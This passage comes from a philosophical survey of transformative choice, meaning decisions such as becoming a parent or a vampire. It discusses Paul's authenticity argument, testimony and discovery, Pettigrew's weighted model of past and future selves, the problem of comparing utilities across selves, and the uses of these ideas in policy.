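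In a passage of the book that Pettigrew quotes, Paul says that people who give up the first-person perspective no longer make their own decisions, and face a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality". Dougherty and colleagues think that this confuses two senses of "first-personal". Deliberation can be first-personal because it involves imagining what an experience would be like, or because it aims at satisfying one's own desires. They see a plausible link between authenticity and aiming at one's own desires, but none between authenticity and imagination. Someone who relies on testimony can still pursue her own desires, and if the testimony is mixed, her choice is more of a gamble but still her own. They admit that it is hard to be sure of this without a developed account of authenticity.

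Pettigrew adds a test for whether someone is merely following the crowd. Suppose 70 per cent of people in a survey assign a high utility to being a parent and 30 per cent a low one, and a reader adopts a credence of 0.7 that she would assign a high utility to it. She then learns that the respondents' preferences about everything else differ drastically from hers. She would abandon the figure, because it is no longer evidence about her own preferences. Someone who was simply deferring to the majority would have no reason to abandon it. Pettigrew contrasts her with a person who obeys a moral code without accepting it, and who really is alienated from her choice.

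In the 2019 reply, Paul shifts the emphasis from evidence to understanding. She could tell a man blind from birth that green would be his favourite colour if he gained sight, but he would not learn from this what seeing green is like. She thinks this matters because such choices involve serious sacrifices. The man could watch films and sunsets with his family, but would lose much of his skill at finding his way by sound and bodily awareness. A woman with a thriving career who has a child will probably earn less and advance more slowly. Even if they would be happier overall, Paul says, knowing what the new life is like would help them understand why the sacrifices are worth making.

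This is a good reason to want more than a number, but it less clearly shows that the number is not enough for making the choice, since an overall utility already takes the drawbacks into account.

Other critics question how much the feel of an experience should matter. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative decisions*, dispute that subjective value is central to these decisions, and Bykvist has called excessive concern with it "texture fetishism". Paul answers that objective values, such as moral ones, matter too, but often don't settle whether to have a child or gain sight. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa can agree with her, because they claim only that a person can estimate subjective value without knowing what the experience is like.

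Paul rejects that claim in the same reply. She allows that what an experience is like may be conceptually distinct from other facts about it, but says that in transformative cases "experience teaches us how to value". Reading a picture book to a toddler, for instance, has a special quality and is more valuable when the child is one's own. Yet a childless reader can learn from this example that parents value reading to their own children more. Paul also says that nobody can learn from a film what fighting in Vietnam was like, and recommends giving more credence to the testimony of people whose suffering we can't imagine. This is sensible advice, but it assumes that we can learn from testimony how bad an experience was without knowing what it was like.

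### The evidence Paul accepts

Paul allows some exceptions to the demand for imagination. According to Villiger, a person can authentically refuse to swim with sharks or to have her legs amputated without anaesthetic, although she has never experienced either. Paul also accepts replacing mental simulation with scientific evidence, which she calls "reflective replacement", when scientists can predict very accurately how good or bad the experience would be. Someone can authentically refuse heroin, for example, because there is clear evidence that taking it would be bad for her in the long term. Pettigrew notes that Paul does not object to using statistics for a trivial choice, such as whether to try Vegemite or Marmite.

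These exceptions weaken her position considerably. If very reliable evidence can replace imagination, imagination is not essential to authentic choice. The problem with ordinary testimony about parenthood would then be its lower reliability, as Dougherty and colleagues had already argued.

But reliability is not enough for Paul either. In the 2019 reply, she supposes that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy afterwards, so experts predict that you would be too. Paul says this is no reason to have one. Her vampires are also delighted to be vampires, but only because they have become vampires. Heroin seems different because the person already wants to avoid the kind of life the evidence predicts, whereas the lobotomy produces contentment by changing what the patient cares about.

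These verdicts are best reconciled by saying that strong evidence is enough when it concerns something the person already cares about, but may not be enough when the experience itself creates the approval. On this reading, the obstacle is the change in preferences, because the prospect of being happy after a lobotomy would be just as poor a reason to have one even if the person knew exactly what that happiness felt like.

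Psychological research offers some support for Paul's account of how people want to choose. Chan describes experiments by Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) in which participants read about decisions where deliberation and intuition conflicted. In one, a method that participants were to assume was accurate identified one possible romantic partner as the better match, but another felt right. Participants strongly favoured the partner who felt right. Across the decisions, they favoured intuition when they thought authenticity was involved. This shows that many people value something like authenticity, but not that following intuition leads them to better or more rational choices. Gilbert's speed daters similarly preferred their own judgement, though it was somewhat less accurate.

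The evidence on how well people imagine unfamiliar lives is mixed. Mathony and Messerli's small comparison found no evidence that people forecast transformative events worse than others. But Villiger quotes a 2016 article in *The Lancet* by Carel, Kidd and Pettigrew, who report that people with serious conditions, from paraplegia to cancer, consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people imagine theirs would be with the same condition. This fits Paul's claim that imagination is a poor guide to such a life, and it is a reason to listen to patients, though their ratings may be higher partly because their preferences have adapted to the condition.

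### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's solution, as Bykvist summarises it, is that someone deciding whether to become a parent, a soldier or a doctor should instead ask whether she wants to discover what it is like to be one. She can know how much she wants to find out without knowing what she will find. In Pettigrew's formal version, the possible acts, the states and the credences stay the same, but the utilities measure only the value of the discovery, which Paul calls revelatory value.

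The proposal is attractive because it respects people who decline a transformative experience. Paul argues that a woman who chooses to stay childless may be choosing to keep her current life and self, even if she would be happier as a mother. Nobody is entitled to conclude that she has failed to see what is good for her. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) make a related point about law and policy. The aim of promoting people's welfare as they themselves judge it gives policymakers no unique answer when people might be happy with whichever life they end up in.

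One of Villiger's three objections to choosing for discovery turns Paul's own argument against her. If the unknown value of having a child might outweigh a wish to pass on one's DNA, it might also outweigh curiosity. A person who wants to know what war is like may find that the knowledge was not worth the horror. Paul could reply that curiosity should decide only when the experience is unlikely to be terrible. But judging that requires a rough estimate of the experience's value, and Paul would have to accept that testimony can provide one.

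It is also unclear what kind of value discovery has. If its value depends on what the new experience is like, the person can't know it beforehand. If it instead consists in something like having a wider range of experience, it is one more value that the unknown experience could outweigh.

The third difficulty is that someone deciding between joining the army and having a child would make a discovery either way. As Chan reports, the philosopher Agnes Callard points out that wanting revelation for its own sake gives someone no way to value one revelation above another. In her 2019 reply, Paul mentions such choices and says that the person must choose to discover one kind of life over another, but she does not say how to rank them.

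Curiosity can also seem the wrong sort of reason. Chan notes that a person who has a child to find out what it is like shows no concern for the child. Paul might answer that the same complaint applies to choosing out of ordinary self-interest. *Choosing to be changed* argues that relying on discovery alone leaves out moral reasons and a person's practical identity, roughly the commitments and goals that make her who she is. A desire for discovery is therefore more plausible as one reason among several.

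### Whether knowing the value is enough

According to Villiger, even if a person miraculously knew the exact subjective value of becoming a parent, Paul would still consider a choice based on that knowledge inauthentic, outside the exceptional cases, because the person had not gained the knowledge by imagining life as a parent. For Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, that person would know enough about the experience to choose. So better surveys of parents would not end the disagreement. Paul thinks that a life-changing choice is about what kind of person to become, and that people should make it with that in mind. Her critics can accept this and still judge the choice by how well it would satisfy the person's preferences. But if having a child would change those preferences, the critics also need to say which ones count.

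## Choosing when one's own values will change

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa agree with Paul that changing preferences are a real difficulty. Standard decision theory ranks options by a person's current preferences and credences. Dougherty and colleagues concede that it has no rule about whether the preferences she expects to have later should count as well. If later preferences should count, either decision theory is an incomplete account of rational choice or someone has to extend it. The three authors cite discussions of the problem going back to 1981 but do not propose a solution.

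Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa deny that the difficulty comes from the novelty of an experience. They consider it closely related to the older question of whether a person's future desires give her reasons to act now. They offer no example of values changing without a new experience, but Pettigrew (2018) gives several in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. In one, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. He can imagine giving money to his children, yet he still has to decide whether to follow his present preferences or his future ones. In the reverse case, a traveller tastes durian for the first time but keeps much the same values.

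### Whether higher-order preferences can settle the conflict

Paul thinks that a person facing a transformative experience can't settle such conflicts by asking which preferences she would prefer to have. In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul (2020) discusses Mrs Black, who does not want life-prolonging treatment if she ever becomes unable to recognise her family. She later develops dementia and can't recognise them, but she is content and wants the treatment. Paul says that the earlier and later selves share no higher-order preference, so there is no fact about what Mrs Black prefers apart from what she prefers at each time. Her family therefore can't assume that her earlier instructions reveal what she really wants.

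This case shows how serious the problem can be but does little to connect it with novelty. If Mrs Black had once had a temporary illness with the same effects, and remembered it well, she would know what her later condition was like, but her earlier and later preferences about treatment could still conflict.

Sometimes a higher-order preference does help. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Giang cares only about serious things but wishes he cared a little more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does, so he has a good reason to spend more time with her. But Pettigrew agrees with Paul that this method can't work in general. Someone who now values being child-free may also approve of valuing it, and may approve of valuing parenthood once she is a parent. Her second-order preferences would then change along with her first-order ones, and appealing to a third order could start a regress. Pettigrew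 also doubts that higher-order preferences have any special authority. A person who likes reality television and wishes she preferred Handel could resolve the tension by dropping the wish.

### Options that a person cannot rank

Dougherty and colleagues mention a second problem about preferences, which arises even if those preferences never change. Suppose a woman expects to be happy with or without a child, but in very different ways, and has no preference between the child-free life (A) and the life with a child (B). Now let A+ be A with a slightly higher salary. She prefers A+ to A, but still has no preference between A+ and B.

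She can't be indifferent between A and B, because they would then have the same utility and she would have to prefer A+ to B. Her options are incommensurable, so her attitudes can't be represented by giving each option a single utility. One response is to use a set of utility functions, all of which rank A+ above A but some of which rank B above both. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa point out that people can have incommensurable preferences about things they have already experienced, so this problem does not depend on novelty either.

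### What present preferences recommend

Paul's vampire example shows that a choice can depend on whether later preferences count. Suppose, for illustration, a woman now gives staying human a utility of 10 and becoming a vampire a utility of 2, but as a vampire she would give her new life 12. If she maximises expected utility by her present preferences, she stays human. The 12 doesn't affect her choice unless she already cares about whether her later preferences will be satisfied.

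She may not know which values she would acquire. Paul imagines a new vampire who can't stand chicken blood and has to resist an urge to attack people. Dougherty and colleagues treat this as ordinary uncertainty about which outcome will occur. The woman might now give a life like that vampire's a utility of 1 and a contented life on chicken blood a utility of 3. If her credence in each is 0.5, becoming a vampire has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and she should still stay human.

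In other cases a person knows what she will come to value and disapproves of it. In a 2014 blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew imagines a liberal who expects to favour harsh immigration policies in 20 years and can choose now which policy will then be in force. The liberal's present preferences favour the liberal policy, and Pettigrew agrees with that choice because the liberal regards those future values as mistaken. Present preferences can also favour restricting one's own later choices, as Fernando's do. Chan recounts Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who expects an inheritance to corrupt his ideals. He tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses them.

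A person may instead expect her values to improve. If she already wants to be more patient, her present preferences can give her a reason to make a choice that will make her so, even if she must give up something else. They do so because patience is better by her present standards. If she would recognise the improvement only after the change, it gives her no reason to make the choice now, unless she already wants to act on wiser values, whatever they turn out to be.

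All these results can change if the woman now wants her future preferences to be satisfied. Suppose that each unit of utility her later self would assign to her life adds k units to the utility she assigns now, and that she will still assign 10 to human life if she stays human. Staying human then has a utility of 10 + 10k, and becoming a vampire has a utility of 2 + 12k. Becoming a vampire has the higher utility only if k is greater than 4, so she would have to care about her later satisfaction more than four times as much as about her other present concerns.

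If she thinks the vampire is equally likely to rate its life 12 or 0, the vampire option scores 2 + 6k and loses however large k is. She can refuse to count the satisfaction of a vampire's values if she disapproves of them, but if she thinks they would be an improvement, she can add a bonus for acquiring them. A bonus of more than 8 would make becoming a vampire the better choice even if k is zero.

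For simple pleasures, a preference of this kind seems obviously right. Pettigrew likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If someone offers on Monday to deliver a tub on Friday, he should ask for chocolate, because he wants to enjoy whatever he eats. His brother, who hated broccoli, refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it. This is funny because the brother really cares about whether his food tastes good to him at the time.

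Pettigrew thinks it would be a mistake to judge every change of values only by how far each moment of a life satisfies the preferences the person has at that moment. Chinara, for example, longs to have written a novel, but she gets little out of writing and will stop caring about the achievement once the book is finished. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, but it seems rational for her to write the novel. The rule would also make it too easy to abandon one's values, since people would have to accept any change that left them slightly better satisfied.

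### Giving the later self a weight

Pettigrew's own solution is to count the preferences of both selves and give each a weight. Let w be the weight of the later self and 1 − w the weight of the present one. Staying human then scores 10, because both selves give it 10. Becoming a vampire scores

(1 − w) × 2 + w × 12 = 2 + 10w

which is greater than 10 only if w is greater than 0.8. The woman should therefore stay human unless she gives the vampire more than four times the weight of her present self. This is the same threshold as before, since k has the same role as w/(1 − w).

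Pettigrew considers the objection that standard decision theory needs no extension, because a person's present utilities can already include whatever concern she has for her later values. He replies that this works only if utilities merely summarise a person's choices, a view that he, like Paul, rejects. He distinguishes what a person values at a particular time from the utilities she should use to make a decision. On his view, her present concern for her later values does not automatically settle how much weight they deserve.

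Pettigrew applies the method to Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now assigns police work a value of 3 and conservation work a value of 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will assign police work a value of 10, whereas conservation work would leave her values as they are. If her present self has weight α, her later self 1 − α and her past selves none, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation work scores 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, so her later self needs a weight of only about 0.29. The calculation has the same form as in the vampire case, but Aneri has less to give up by her present standards.

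The full theory covers every past, present and future self, and combines their utilities with the person's current credences. Pettigrew proposes that the weight given to each self may depend partly on how closely the selves are connected, whether by shared memories, beliefs or values, or because one has benefited from the other's sacrifices. A vampire who shared few of the woman's values would tend to get a low weight, which favours staying human.

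That answer has a problem, which Pettigrew noticed in his earlier paper on Paul. If a childless person discounts the values she would have as a parent only because they differ from her present ones, she is being parochial, especially if she thinks those values are reasonable. But if she gives them full weight, she may end up acting on values she does not hold. Pettigrew's formula describes this trade-off precisely but does not determine how anyone should make it.

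### Comparing utilities between selves

The vampire calculation also assumes that the woman's 10 and the vampire's 12 are on the same scale. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it represents, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Doubling the vampire's scale turns 12 into 24 without changing the vampire's preferences, but the vampire option then scores 2 + 22w, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 8/22, or about 0.36. Adding 5 to the vampire's original scale turns 12 into 17 and lowers the threshold to about 0.53. The method therefore requires a way to match both the units and the zero points of the two scales.

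Pettigrew rejects several ways of comparing utilities between a person's different selves. One is to set every self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. But then a man who dreams up a more horrible worst outcome would raise the utility of having a lemon ice cream, although he wants it no more than before. Another, from the economist John Harsanyi, is for a person to imagine being each self in turn and judge which she would rather be. Paul's argument directly threatens this method, because she denies that people can imagine their transformed selves well enough.

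Pettigrew prefers to solve this by matching intervals. Aneri might judge that her liking for life as a police officer has grown by exactly as much as the difference she used to see between two other outcomes. Two suitable judgements of this kind are enough to fix the scale. In the vampire case, someone who remembered being human might judge that her liking for vampire life had grown by as much as the difference she once saw between staying human and some outcome she rated at 0. That would support a figure of 12 rather than 24.

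But the woman needs this comparison before she is bitten, and only someone who has already changed can make it from memory. She would have to rely on other vampires, who may not remember well how strongly they once wanted things. Novelty therefore makes the weighting harder. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa can still say that this is a shortage of evidence rather than a new kind of problem, because a person whose values have changed gradually may also be unsure how strongly she used to want something.

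One of two objections Paul raises in a 2022 review of Pettigrew's book, which Chan summarises, is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Pettigrew does describe a person as a kind of corporation, with the present self as its chief executive, and his formula resembles those for combining the preferences of a group. Paul thinks the choice is hard because the woman is deciding about her own future, and that Pettigrew's approach leaves this out. Appealing to a present preference for one's own later satisfaction avoids the comparison with other people, but leaves open how strong that preference should be.

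Paul's other objection is that comparisons between selves may not be meaningful. She cites research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare, which suggests that such comparisons are difficult. If a woman rates her life at 8 both before and after losing her sight, we can't tell from the figures alone whether she is equally well off or has started using the scale differently. This objection seems the more damaging, since without comparable utilities the threshold for w could be almost anything. It also applies to anyone who wants to count later preferences by adding them up, even someone who does so because she cares about them now.

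Chan also mentions an alternative by R. A. Briggs, who gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some time in her life over those she would have had if she had chosen differently, but does not favour her present preferences over her past or future ones. This is harder to apply to the vampire case, because the choice determines which later preferences she will actually have.

### Being glad afterwards

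Paul's vampires give the woman a simpler argument for joining them, which is that she will be glad she did. One of her neighbours, a vegetarian who practised Buddhism, was bitten against her will and now loves being a vampire. Elizabeth Harman criticised such "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning in a 2009 paper. As in Harman's case of the teenage mother, the woman may be right that she will be glad, but that does not show that joining is the better choice.

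In a similar example from Pettigrew, Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer having had them to having had any other, but that is plainly no reason to conceive now.

He traces the mistake to a faulty comparison. Suppose that after conceiving now, Deborah would value life with this child at 9 and life with the child she might have had at 5. After waiting, she would value life with the later child at 10. Her prediction that she will be glad rests on comparing 9 with 5, both from the standpoint of the mother who did not wait. The relevant comparison is between 9 and 10, the value each future self would give to the life she actually has. Deborah must also count her present preferences, which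 strongly favour waiting.

The same diagnosis explains cases in which a person will regret whatever she does. Cheragh has an idea for a novel that meets her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so the finished book would disappoint her, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. In Pettigrew's calculation, neither regret counts, because each concerns a life she did not choose. That seems too strict if the regret is painful, because the pain makes the chosen life worse and should lower its utility.

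Harman's criticism does not undermine the Mystery Closet, because nothing suggests that the closet changes the preferences people use to judge it, as the vampire's bite does.

### Big decisions

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised the problem of changing values in a 2006 paper, several years before Paul's work. She discussed "big decisions", such as emigrating or having a child, which are hard or impossible to reverse and change a person's beliefs and desires so deeply that the person becomes someone different. According to Chan, Ullmann-Margalit thought that people therefore cannot make such decisions rationally. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) says that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit raise essentially the same question about which preferences should count. This supports Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, since Ullmann-Margalit's version does not require the experience to be unimaginable.

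Chang denies that either version defeats standard approaches to rational choice. She thinks the more serious challenge comes from choices that change a person in the act of choosing, rather than through later events. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a life of luxury to volunteer in a war zone may become a different person by making that commitment. On Chang's view, the commitment can create a reason to go, whereas standard approaches assume that reasons must exist before the choice. Her view is most promising when the options are incommensurable, because the woman who can't rank life with a child against life without one could give herself a reason by committing to one of them. It is less clear how committing would help someone who prefers to stay human but expects that, as a vampire, they would be glad to have become one.

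The same difficulty affects policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed testing a government "nudge" towards a choice by whether the people nudged end up better off, as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes Paul and Sunstein's worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led to a change in their values. If a government nudged people towards parenthood, most new parents might approve, but the same people might have been equally content without children.

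Since the test can't decide such cases, Paul and Sunstein suggest in their 2025 article that policymakers might ask which life contains more welfare, although they acknowledge serious questions about incommensurability. A direct measure of welfare could distinguish between two lives that people would endorse equally. But policymakers would then have to compare the welfare of a contented parent with that of the contented childless person she might have been. If their measure relied on people's own ratings, they would face the same problem of matching scales as the woman deciding whether to become a vampire.
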